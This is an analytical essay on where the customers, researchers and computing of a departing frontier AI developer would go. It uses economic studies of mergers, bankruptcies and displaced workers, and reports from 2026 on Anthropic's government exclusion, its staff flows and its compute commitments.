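Some customers leave a market because they no longer need the seller. Rover, the largest American website for finding a pet sitter, bought its closest competitor, DogVacay, in March 2017 and shut it within four months. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2022) uses data on the same people's bookings on both sites. It compares areas that Rover already dominated, where the merger changed little, with similar areas where DogVacay had a larger share.

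DogVacay's users were more likely than Rover's to leave the market. Many never moved their profiles to Rover, and those who did booked less often and were less successful at finding a match. Losses were greatest among people who had booked the same sitter several times. Some of them probably kept the sitter and arranged the work directly, so their bookings no longer appeared in any platform's sales. Similarly, a business that ran an open-weight model on its own computers after its AI supplier closed would still use AI but wouldn't appear in the other developers' revenue.

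Yet total bookings hardly differed between the two kinds of area. Rover's existing users booked more after the merger because the larger site gave them more sitters to choose from, and this almost exactly offset the loss of DogVacay's users. Tracking only the displaced customers would have wrongly suggested that the closure shrank the market. The offsetting effect is probably weaker in AI, since a business gains little directly when another business adopts the same model, but it is still a reason to measure rivals' total sales after an exit as well as the number of customers who switch to them. A merger can also hurt users if the two sites suited different kinds of people, according to the study's summary in ProMarket (2021).

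The last of these studies measured time instead of money. Aridor (2022), in *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, recruited 410 people, mostly through university research pools, and tracked their phones for five weeks. For one or two of those weeks, software blocked either Instagram or YouTube. Blocking Instagram raised the time people spent on other social apps by 22.7 percent and on communication apps, such as messaging, by about 10 percent. Participants had been spending around an hour a day on social apps, including about 30 minutes on Instagram, and around an hour on communication apps. A rough calculation therefore suggests that about seven minutes went to other social apps and six to communication apps, which is less than half of the time they had spent on Instagram. Total phone use fell. A later version of the paper, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*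 (2025), reports that people also switched substantially to activities away from screens.

People who lost YouTube did not spend measurably more time on other entertainment apps, but they spent 15.1 percent more time on social apps. An official list of YouTube's competitors, drawn up by product category, would have left out the social apps they turned to. Aridor points out that a permanent shutdown would probably send more people to rival apps than these estimates suggest, because habits would have time to change and users' friends would have to move too. Short outages of an AI service would also underestimate how many customers would switch if the developer left for good, because many would wait out a two-day outage.

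Across these cases, customers left the market when they already had a tolerable substitute that no rival was selling, such as a car in the driveway or a pet sitter's phone number. A company that has built its software around an AI model usually has no such substitute. It could hire people to do the work, but trying another model would be quicker and usually cheaper. Rivals would therefore probably gain most of a departing developer's business revenue, perhaps 80 percent or more. That figure is a judgment based on these cases. The share could be lower among individual subscribers, who can more easily give up the service or use a free one.

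### When AI companies have lost or refused customers

AI developers have cut off groups of customers several times without leaving the frontier. OpenAI, for example, ended access from China in 2024. Chinese businesses that had relied on its models all had to choose a new supplier at the same time, and they could turn to domestic developers. Raval and colleagues suggest that a forced switch gives competitors an unusual reason to court customers, because people are normally slow to leave a supplier they know. If OpenAI wanted to slow Chinese AI, the revenue its former customers took to Chinese developers worked against that aim.

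In 2025 Anthropic cut back access to Claude for Windsurf, a tool for writing software that offers models from several developers. A programmer who used Claude through Windsurf could switch to another model there or use Claude through a different tool. Only switching models gave a rival developer new revenue. Later that year Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. They had to look for another supplier, but, as with OpenAI's decision, the cut-off did not require Anthropic to reduce its frontier training. These episodes can therefore show where customers go, but not what happens to a departing developer's researchers or computers.

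The closest thing to a forced exit is Anthropic's exclusion from US government work in 2026. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which is skeptical of the company's motives, describes how it happened. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorized for the government's classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. During renewal talks, the department asked Anthropic to remove those restrictions, and the company refused. On February 27, 2026, the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain.

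Nine weeks later, on May 1, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, train large models that compete directly with Claude. Oracle and Nvidia mainly supply computing, so not every company on the list could have replaced Claude.

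The announcement lists the suppliers but not how much of Anthropic's former work each one received, so nobody can calculate diversion ratios from it. Some of these companies might also have won agreements if Anthropic had stayed, since a department that wants AI on its networks has reasons to use more than one supplier. Still, the military responded to losing its supplier by signing up others, and doing without AI seems to have had little appeal.

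The case also shows how an exit can change the terms on which customers get AI. The department described the permitted use under the new agreements as "lawful operational use", which is broader than Anthropic's terms allowed. Individual contracts may set their own limits, but if they don't, Anthropic's removal opened the way to uses it had refused, and its two restrictions protected people only while it was the supplier. Opponents of exit could fairly cite this case, but so could supporters, because Anthropic lost the contract by insisting on a safety condition while it was still in the race. That suggests its presence at the frontier gave it little power over this customer.

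Courts have since disagreed about the exclusion. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a California court found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. Customers who expect a supplier to return may behave differently from those who know it has left permanently. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin after about a year, when a state law overrode the city's rule.

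### How easily customers can switch

Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies sell models from several developers, so a business can sometimes change models without finding a new supplier. It still has to rewrite some of its instructions to the model, test the results and perhaps repeat its security checks. This might take days for a chat assistant and months for software that a bank or hospital depends on.

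Businesses that already use two developers' models can switch fastest, because they have already done much of the work. Their choices are also the easiest to predict. If 60 of a departing developer's 100 customers already pay for C's model and only 20 pay for B's, C will probably gain more of them even if B is larger overall. A survey of which models each customer uses would therefore predict where customers will go better than market shares do, particularly if it weighted customers by spending.

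Even the biggest AI companies sometimes use a competitor's model. Fudan University lists Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple among the roughly 40 organizations that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Google could have searched its software for flaws with its own models alone, but evidently saw some value in using Claude too. If Anthropic had closed, Google could have relied on its own models, and no other developer would necessarily have gained a sale.

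The Pentagon reached new agreements nine weeks after Anthropic's exclusion, which gives some idea of how quickly a customer can switch in a difficult case. Classified networks have unusually strict security requirements, so many commercial customers could probably move sooner. But signing an agreement is only the start of a move, and the Pentagon may have begun talking to other suppliers during its dispute with Anthropic.

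Access to several suppliers also affects what a buyer would gain by acquiring a cautious developer. *To Combine or Not?* (2026), a study of acquisitions among online platforms, found that customers may not gather on the buyer's service when they can easily reach a substitute. A rival that bought Anthropic for its customers could therefore lose many of them to a third developer, although it would keep the models and computers. The pet-sitting study gives a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding. Few people had used both sites, but the overall result was much the same in places where more people had.

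A developer that stopped training new models but kept selling its existing ones would lose customers more gradually than one that closed. Customers who needed the most capable model would leave within months, but those with simple, unchanging tasks might stay for years, so rivals would gain the revenue later.

### From customers to frontier training

A customer's move to a rival increases the risk from frontier development only if it leads to more frontier work. Part of the customer's payment covers the cost of running the model, and the rival may spend some of the rest on sales staff, older products or dividends.

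To use invented numbers, suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue leaves the race, ending the $40 billion a year it spent on frontier work. Rivals gain 80 percent of its revenue, or $40 billion. Serving the new customers costs half of that, and the rivals put half of the remaining $20 billion into frontier work. Although they gained most of the revenue, they replaced only $10 billion of the $40 billion in frontier spending, a recapture rate of 25 percent.

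The calculation changes if investors respond to the rivals' extra revenue. Suppose they invest another 50 cents in the rivals for every extra dollar of revenue, and the rivals spend all of that investment on frontier work. That adds $20 billion and raises the recapture rate to 75 percent. If nothing else about the rivals changed, the exit of a developer with a relative hazard of 0.7 would lower total risk without the investor response and slightly raise it with the response. Customers behave the same way in both cases, so even a perfect measurement of diversion would not be enough to determine whether exit lowers risk.

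Anthropic's finances suggest that a developer's training depends only weakly on its customers in the short run. The company said the government's restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But less than three months after the order, it completed a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and in June it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Losing a prominent customer did not visibly reduce its frontier work, so winning that customer probably did little to increase the frontier work of OpenAI or Google, which were already spending heavily.

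This is one case, and the investors may have expected the courts to reverse the exclusion or other customers to make up for it. They were also buying a share of future sales, so they could overlook the loss of one customer, but probably not the loss of most customers or a rival's sudden gain of the same number.

Over several years, spending on computing power must come to depend more on revenue from customers. The money Anthropic has raised from investors so far would cover less than a fifth of what it has committed to spend on computing power. Customers will have to pay for much of the rest, or at least buy enough to convince lenders and new investors that they eventually will. If Anthropic's rivals have made commitments on a similar scale, an extra $40 billion a year could determine whether they can afford the later stages of their plans, even if it didn't affect next month's training.

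The effect also depends on which rival gains the customers. Google's parent company has large profits from advertising, so it could pay for a lot of frontier work without any new AI customers. New revenue may make more difference to a company with no other business. If a former Anthropic customer switches to a free open-weight model, the money goes mostly to whoever supplies the computers, and the model's developer may receive nothing. The seller's costs matter too. In the vending experiments, some removals lowered the manufacturer's revenue but raised the machine operator's profits, because customers switched to snacks that cost the operator less to buy.

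New customers can slow a rival's training for a while because serving them takes chips. A developer that cannot get more chips might raise prices, limit how much each customer can use, or postpone a training run. Some New York hospitals faced a similar shortage of capacity after Hurricane Sandy. Five that had never been more than 90 percent full exceeded that level in both of the months after the storm, but they took in at least as many displaced patients as predicted. AI developers might likewise accept the new customers despite the strain, especially if they expected to keep them for years. Rivals would then do somewhat less frontier work in the first months after an exit and more later, once the new revenue had paid for more chips. They could avoid the initial slowdown if they took over the departing developer's computers along with its customers.

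Customers also affect risk through what they do with the models. A company that moves its automated agents from a carefully monitored service to a poorly monitored one immediately increases the chance of an accident, even if its new supplier never trains another model. For this risk, the number of customers who switch matters more than the revenue they bring. The 20 percent or so who stop using frontier models would reduce it directly. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who want help building a weapon, because they need only the least protected model and may never have been the cautious developer's customers.

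## Where the researchers and engineers go

A rival that hires researchers from a developer leaving the race gains people who already know how to train frontier models. It may also get teams that work well together and knowledge that their old employer never published. Picking up the developer's customers brings in revenue, which the rival may or may not spend on frontier training.

A rival that hires a tenth of the staff gets roughly a tenth of their individual skill, but only fragments of their teams. Knowledge can spread through a single hire. If one engineer knows a method that makes training 5 percent more efficient, and a rival twice the size of the closed firm adopts it, the rival gains the equivalent of 10 percent of the closed firm's effort.

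### Inventors after a firm fails

Patents name both the inventor and the employer, so economists can follow inventors from job to job. *Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) tracked American inventors at 951 firms that filed for bankruptcy between 1980 and 2015. Those who kept inventing became 3 to 4 percent less productive, on average, over the next ten years. That probably understates the loss, because the researchers measured changes in one plus the number of patents a year, and the typical inventor filed fewer than one. The number of patents they filed fell by perhaps 7 to 9 percent.

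Inventors who relied on colleagues lost more productivity. Those who had shared every patent with a coworker saw an extra 6 percent fall in patents and an extra 10 percent fall in citations per patent, compared with those who had worked alone. Around the time of the bankruptcy, an inventor's chance of still working with at least three quarters of the old team dropped by a third. New teams formed within about two years, but the productivity gap took around five years to close.

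Only 73 percent of the inventors were still filing patents a year after the bankruptcy, and about half after five years. Some of those who stopped would have retired or moved into management anyway, and others may have kept inventing without patenting.

Team-dependent inventors lost about twice as much when their firm went into liquidation as in the average bankruptcy, but they had no extra loss when another industrial company bought it. An AI developer that wanted to keep its abilities away from rivals would therefore do better to close than to sell itself.

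Acquisitions look more damaging in *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi), which covers drug companies between 1988 and 2015. A takeover raised the chance that an inventor at the acquired firm would stop patenting by 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points, and the chance of leaving for another company by 12.2 to 18.9 points. Inventors who left produced about 30 percent less than similar inventors whose firms did not merge. Those who stayed also produced less, unless they worked with the buyer's scientists.

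The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different comparison groups. Baghai and colleagues compare acquired firms with other bankrupt firms, where work was also disrupted, while Ornaghi and Cassi compare them with undisrupted firms. A thriving AI developer that quit over safety would be more like the drug companies, so 30 percent is a reasonable upper estimate of what its researchers would lose by moving. They might lose less, since the leading AI developers train similar models on similar chips.

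Studies of broken teams suggest a smaller loss. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) found that eight years after a co-inventor died young, American inventors' citation-weighted patents were down 15 percent and their earnings 4 percent. An earlier draft of the paper used 4,714 such deaths. Shared experience also matters in other skilled work. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) found that heart patients were 10 to 14 percent less likely to die within 30 days when their doctors had worked together substantially more.

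Colleagues separated by a closure, unlike those separated by a death, can work together again. In the bankruptcy study, pairs of inventors who had collaborated unusually closely were about twice as likely as the average pair to move to the same new employer. A rival with enough money could hire a whole team at once and avoid much of the loss from splitting it up.

### Nortel and Nokia

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone network equipment, employed nearly 100,000 people in 2000 and went bankrupt in 2009. In *Anchors Away!*, Spencer, Kedron and Kogler (2017) used patents to track its inventors. In Ottawa, where Nortel had its main laboratory, a large majority of those who kept inventing went to big existing companies with similar technology. Few founded successful start-ups. Ericsson, a competitor, paid $1.13 billion for Nortel's wireless business and hired 1,600 former Nortel workers, according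 to IT World Canada's *Nortel bankruptcy*.

Most of Nortel's employees had left by the time the company was broken up. *The Benefits of an Apathetic Anchor* (Ornston and Camargo, 2021) reports that its Ottawa workforce had shrunk from about 15,000 at its peak to 4,500. Technology employment in the city fell by about a fifth between 2001 and 2006. Nortel shed many of those workers after the dot-com crash, when few competitors could hire them. AI developers are expanding fast, so people leaving one today have far better prospects.

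Former Nokia employees scattered much more widely. *Structural change in the ICT sector* (Ali-Yrkkö, Kuosmanen and Pajarinen, 2022) used Finnish government records to trace 21,330 people who left the company between 2009 and 2014. A year after leaving, 62 percent had jobs, and by 2017, 77 percent did. Only about 40 percent of those with jobs still worked in information technology, or roughly three in ten of all who had left Nokia. Senior staff found work much faster than the rest.

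*Knowledge Spillovers from Superstar Tech Firms* (2024) examined firms that hired Nokia workers after the company's phone division closed and found no strong evidence that these firms grew faster or became more productive. Nokia's case probably understates what rival AI developers would gain, because a researcher who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI would do nearly the same job as before, while a phone engineer who joins a bank has to learn a different one.

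Location also affects whether inventors keep inventing after their firm closes or is sold. Haller (2022) studied inventors from 110 American firms that had closed, gone bankrupt, merged or been bought. As few as 20 percent patented again in some regions, compared with 70 percent in others. Inventors did best in cities with many firms working on varied technologies, and the most productive and best-connected found work most easily. The San Francisco area has several frontier AI developers competing for the same people, so if one closed, the outcome for its staff would probably resemble that in the 70 percent regions.

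### When AI researchers have moved together

No frontier developer has come closer to losing its whole staff than OpenAI did in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. Within three days of the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The board reinstated Altman, and the staff stayed.

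Over 90 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, but that figure is a poor forecast of how many would have gone. The signatories wanted their old company back, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so staff who moved could have resumed much the same work. Still, if a developer's staff disagree with its decision to leave the race and a rich company is ready to hire them, they may be able to reverse that decision.

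Since then, large technology companies have several times hired a start-up's key people and paid to license its technology, without buying the company itself.

| Start-up and date | Who hired | Staff who moved | Work afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft | Most of about 70 | Built Microsoft's own large models |
| Adept, June 2024 | Amazon | Chief executive and much of the technical team | Built AI agents at a new Amazon laboratory |
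| Character.AI, August 2024 | Google | About 30 of 130 | Co-founder Noam Shazeer helped lead Gemini, Google's main model |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | Google | About 40 of 250 | Built AI coding tools |

The buyers chose whom to hire, mostly researchers and senior engineers. Google hired 30 people from Character.AI, 23 percent of its staff, including the person it most wanted, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion for the deal. The number of people who moved doesn't show how much research capacity moved with them. If those 30 people had done 80 percent of Character.AI's model research (an invented figure), Google would have gained most of the company's research capacity by hiring less than a quarter of its staff. Most of Windsurf's other employees soon joined Cognition, another maker of coding tools, which bought the rest of the company.

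Hiring a team doesn't guarantee that it stays. *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* (Somers) describes a study of start-up acquisitions in which 33 percent of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12 percent of ordinary recruits with similar backgrounds. Shazeer stayed at Google longer than that, but left for OpenAI in June 2026. People who move from one frontier developer to another are still doing frontier work, so this turnover changes which rival benefits but doesn't lower the recapture rate.

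Departures from xAI show that well-known researchers don't automatically go to the nearest competitor. All 11 people who founded the company with Elon Musk have left. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI, but Christian Szegedy started a company that automates mathematics, Igor Babuschkin set up an investment firm, and Greg Yang stepped back because of illness. Four people are too few for a meaningful percentage, and founders are freer to do something else than the engineers who worked for them.

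### Current hiring

More systematic figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 60 percent of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three rivals: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Some of the others are still building advanced AI, such as David Silver, whose new London company has raised $1.1 billion.

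These people left by choice, often for a better offer. A closure would also release people with weaker offers, and people who were happy where they were and might take time off. But it would also release many who had turned down rivals only because they preferred their current employer. It isn't obvious which group is larger, so 60 percent seems a fair starting point for a closure too.

If a cautious developer left the race, its rivals would have room for its researchers and engineers. OpenAI's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 97 percent a year since 2022. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, while Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost.

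Anthropic's exit could also help rivals by ending its recruitment of their staff. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by the investment firm SignalFire that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If Anthropic closed, its competitors could hire its staff and would also keep many of the people it would otherwise have hired from them. Estimates of rivals' gains that count only Anthropic's employees on the day of closure omit the people those rivals would keep.

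### Staff who chose a cautious employer

People who joined a company because of its concern about safety might refuse to work for its rivals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Amodei would not match the salaries Meta was offering. But DeepMind's figure is nearly as high, and Anthropic's shares were gaining value quickly, so retention is weak evidence of how many people stayed on principle.

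Rapid growth has probably diluted that group. Nolan puts the growth of Anthropic's research and engineering workforce at about 152 percent a year. At that rate, at least three in five of its researchers and engineers would have joined within the past year. A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern about new recruits coming for the money and not the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

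OpenAI's past departures show where safety-minded researchers go when they lose faith in an employer. Amodei's group founded Anthropic, another frontier developer. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on how to control superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic. Others left the industry. Paul Christiano started a nonprofit research group and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic closed, people in Leike's position would lose the most obvious place to go.

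People who are concerned about AI are often still willing to build it. Most of the 1,200 laboratory employees who asked the government to prepare for a slowdown kept working at frontier developers. If a cautious developer closed, many of its staff might reason as Anthropic does now and conclude that they would do more good inside a rival than outside it. If they did safety work there, counting it as frontier development that had moved to the rival would overstate the danger, although how much influence they would have is a separate question.

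Nonprofits and governments could hire some of the rest, but they are small and pay much less. A developer with money left could fund new research groups before it closed, which would give people who wanted to leave the race somewhere to work.

If a fifth of the staff refused frontier jobs on principle and three quarters of the rest accepted them, 60 percent of the staff would end up doing frontier work at rivals, which happens to match the DeepMind figure. If half refused, about 38 percent would end up doing that work.

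### What the law allows

California law makes it easy for employees to join a competitor. It voids almost any agreement that would stop them, and since 2024 the ban has explicitly covered agreements signed in other states. Fortune lists strict non-competes among the ways AI companies keep researchers. These agreements can be enforced in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, but not against most employees in San Francisco.

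Non-competes also affect how productive people are after they move. Baghai and colleagues found that where courts enforced them strongly, team members were less likely to join the same new employer, and inventors who depended on teams lost more of their output. California scores zero on the enforcement index they used. Its law therefore helps rivals hire a departing developer's staff quickly and keep the teams intact.

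Under trade-secret law, the developer can sue a former employee who takes code, data or confidential documents. It has much less control over what people remember, such as which experiments failed, and California courts won't keep someone out of a job just because the work might tempt them to use a former employer's secrets. Information can also leak before anyone changes jobs. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple workers, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

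A secret is also protected only if its owner is willing to sue. In a liquidation, creditors would want to sell the developer's unpublished methods to the highest bidder, who would probably be a rival. A developer that closed while it still had money could avoid this by leaving the methods to a trust with a budget for lawyers.

The developer could also keep paying its staff not to work for anyone else. Paying 2,000 researchers $2 million each a year (an invented figure) would cost $4 billion, about 6 percent of what Anthropic raised in its last funding round. The leading companies are only months apart, so rivals would probably work out most of the developer's secret methods within a year. After a year's paid leave, what the staff knew of those methods would therefore be worth much less to a rival.

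In California, though, the developer couldn't make anyone accept or complete the leave, because employees could resign at any time and join a competitor the next day. Giving them good research to do would keep more of them than money alone, and Dickens's proposal that a developer spend its remaining budget on safety research would also provide such work. Companies that pause face a milder version of this problem, since ambitious researchers may not wait long for training to resume.

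### An estimate for staff

We can estimate how much of a departing developer's human effort rivals would gain by multiplying the share of its staff who take frontier jobs with them by how productive those people are after the move. The estimate should then be reduced because some of them will fill jobs that rivals would otherwise have given to someone else. If a rival has a fixed number of vacancies, or too few chips for everyone's experiments, a hundred excellent recruits may add the work of only sixty.

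The last column below adds the people the developer would have hired in the coming year, assuming that it would have doubled its staff and that 40, 60 or 80 percent of these recruits add to rivals' frontier work instead.

| | Share who join rivals' frontier teams | Output after moving | Net addition | Current staff recaptured | Including future recruits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 40% | 70% | 60% | 17% | 28% |
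| Middle | 60% | 85% | 75% | 38% | 49% |
| High | 80% | 95% | 90% | 68% | 74% |

The 40 percent in the low case assumes that nearly half the staff refuse on principle, and the case's output figure comes from drug-company inventors who changed employers. The high case assumes that rivals hire whole teams and have plenty of chips for them. The DeepMind data support the middle case's 60 percent. The net addition is the weakest part of the estimate, because none of these studies measured who would have been hired if the displaced inventors had not been. If the net addition fell from 75 to 50 percent in the middle case, rivals would recapture only about a quarter of the current staff's effort.

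For a developer with a relative hazard of 0.7, exit stops lowering risk when total recapture reaches 70 percent. Staff effort alone exceeds that level only in the high case, where future recruits bring it to 74 percent. Unpublished methods could raise recapture in any of the cases, since one new hire can share them with a rival's entire workforce.

### As AI does more of the research

Researchers' output also depends on the AI models they use, which the discussion above leaves out. If Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled the output of Anthropic's researchers, as their median estimate in March suggested, about three quarters of that output depended on a model that would not move with them. A researcher who joined a rival would have to use the rival's model. If that model only tripled their output, they would produce 25 percent less than before, even with the same skills and colleagues.

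Automation also makes each person who knows how to direct these systems more valuable. A rival might need to hire only a few dozen of the departing staff to learn how their old employer organized its AI research, and it could then apply those methods across all of its own computers. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, recently returned to OpenAI, reportedly to work on AI that improves AI. A developer that wanted to slow the spread of its methods would need to persuade people like Weng not to join rivals, and a general offer of paid leave might not be enough.

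The offer may also become less attractive over time. Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to take a rival's money now, because a year away from frontier work could use up most of the time their skills remain scarce.

Staff may eventually matter less as AI systems do more of the research. If AI systems did 90 percent of a developer's research, rivals could recapture only a tenth of that effort by hiring its staff. What happened to most of the rest would depend on who got the developer's chips and whether anyone could still run its models.

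## What happens to the computers and the money

When a developer leaves the frontier race, most of the computers it gives up belong to other companies. Those companies, some of which train frontier models themselves, will look for new customers. Investors might also give rivals the money that would have paid for the developer's next set of computers, unless the exit makes them warier of the whole industry.

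### From chips to training runs

Frontier models run on specialized chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A data center operator puts tens of thousands of them in one place, links them with fast cables, and supplies power and cooling. During a training run, the chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal settings. The same chips can run small experiments or answer customers' questions, so a developer can shift them between research and sales.

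A shortage of any one part holds up the rest. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes computing capacity that a developer has under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is online. The site for capacity contracted for 2029 may now be a field with no electricity supply.

Anthropic rents most of its computing from cloud companies, which own the data centers and chips that Claude runs on (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Most of this computing goes into research. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on computing for serving customers. The $9.7 billion may be the total for both. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the whole computing bill for the second quarter at $5.6 billion,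 so if Kahn's two figures were separate, Anthropic would have spent more in the first quarter, when it was much smaller. Either way, serving customers took no more than about a quarter of the money.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations as of its November 10 filing, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Forlini describes the deals with SpaceX and with the partners in "Anthropic Direct", a plan for other companies to build and run data centers for Anthropic.

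| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Pays the difference; can cancel only over a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Can cancel over a breach, or cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered |
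| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Reportedly 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic Direct partners | $125.2 billion, before interest | Five-year leases | Terms not public |

The rest of the total covers other suppliers and leases. Google has also agreed to provide more TPUs from 2028 to 2031 at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, which Anthropic does not include in its list of obligations.

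*Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which draws on the suppliers' own filings, reports that either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreement with 90 days' notice. The two companies signed a series of deals between May and October, and the later ones may have different terms. If they don't, Anthropic could end its SpaceX commitments far more easily than its others. Spread evenly, the SpaceX commitments come to about $33 billion a year, nearly as much as the $34 billion a year that Sean calculates for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together.

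If Anthropic left, the owner of xAI would therefore get back the most computing power, and get it soonest. Google would come next, and it could use its TPUs immediately for Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft also build models, though neither is among the leaders. Anthropic already worries, as a customer, that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they would be free to do so if it left.

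These companies would also lose a customer. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX earns more than half its money by renting out AI compute. So Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer, is helping to pay for xAI. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would get its chips back but lose much of the income that pays for running them and buying more. Any estimate of what rivals gain from the chips should subtract the lost rent.

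### Idle equipment in other industries

In *Displaced Capital* (2001), Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro followed machinery from aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s, when military spending was falling. After adjusting for age, the equipment sold for an average of about 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost, and more specialized equipment sold at a bigger discount. Other aerospace companies bought far more of the machinery than their share of new machinery purchases would suggest. Winding down the plants and selling everything was slow.

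So the surviving firms bought a large share of the machines even though their whole industry was shrinking. They paid little, partly because they had little use for extra capacity. AI developers, by contrast, have been short of capacity for years.

Whether a departing developer's buildings are reused depends heavily on how many other firms could use them. *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy* (2019), by Shai Bernstein, Emanuele Colonnelli and Benjamin Iverson, compares the sites of liquidated and reorganized firms. American courts assign bankruptcy cases to judges at random, and some judges order liquidation much more readily than others, so chance decided which outcome many similar firms faced. Years later, the liquidated firms' sites were used less than those of the reorganized firms, mainly where few other firms could use the site or where it was hard to borrow money. A data center in Virginia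 with a large power supply has many possible users, but fewer firms could use one designed around a single developer's unusual chips.

Aircraft are easier to reuse than either, because an airline can fly them to wherever customers are. In *The Impact of Bankruptcy on Airline Service Levels* (2003), Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose found no clear fall in total flights at small or large American airports after an airline serving them went bankrupt, though service at medium-sized airports suffered. Most of these airlines kept flying during bankruptcy, so this is a weaker test than a closure. Computing power resembles aircraft in that it can serve users elsewhere, since a developer in San Francisco can use chips in Tennessee without moving them.

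The chip industry offers a closer parallel to a developer that stops frontier work but stays in business. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, which manufactured chips that other companies designed, stopped developing 7-nanometer chips, then the most advanced generation. It judged the cost too high for the business it could expect. AMD, its most important customer, announced that TSMC in Taiwan, which was already producing the first of AMD's 7-nanometer chips, would make all of them. IBM, which had also been counting on GlobalFoundries, turned to Samsung. That left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel pursuing the most advanced chips.

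Rivals picked up practically all of the advanced orders, but they did not get GlobalFoundries' factories, which the company kept using to make older kinds of chip, some of them for AMD. TSMC had to build its own capacity for the new orders. A chip factory needs new equipment for each generation, so GlobalFoundries' existing plants were of little use at the frontier. By contrast, if an AI developer stops training models, rivals with the right software could train on its AI chips the next day.

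### Would rivals reuse the chips?

Nvidia's GPUs are the easiest to reuse because every major developer already has software for them. TPUs and Trainium chips are more specialized. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent "years of significant investment" on software that spreads its work across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. A rival without such software would need time to make good use of a large block of Trainium chips. Google designed the TPUs, so it could use them without this delay.

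It is harder to establish how scarce the chips are, because the evidence changed within a few months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term deals between July and September, and that these deals cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. A company pays a premium like that when it can't get enough computing any other way. But by late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

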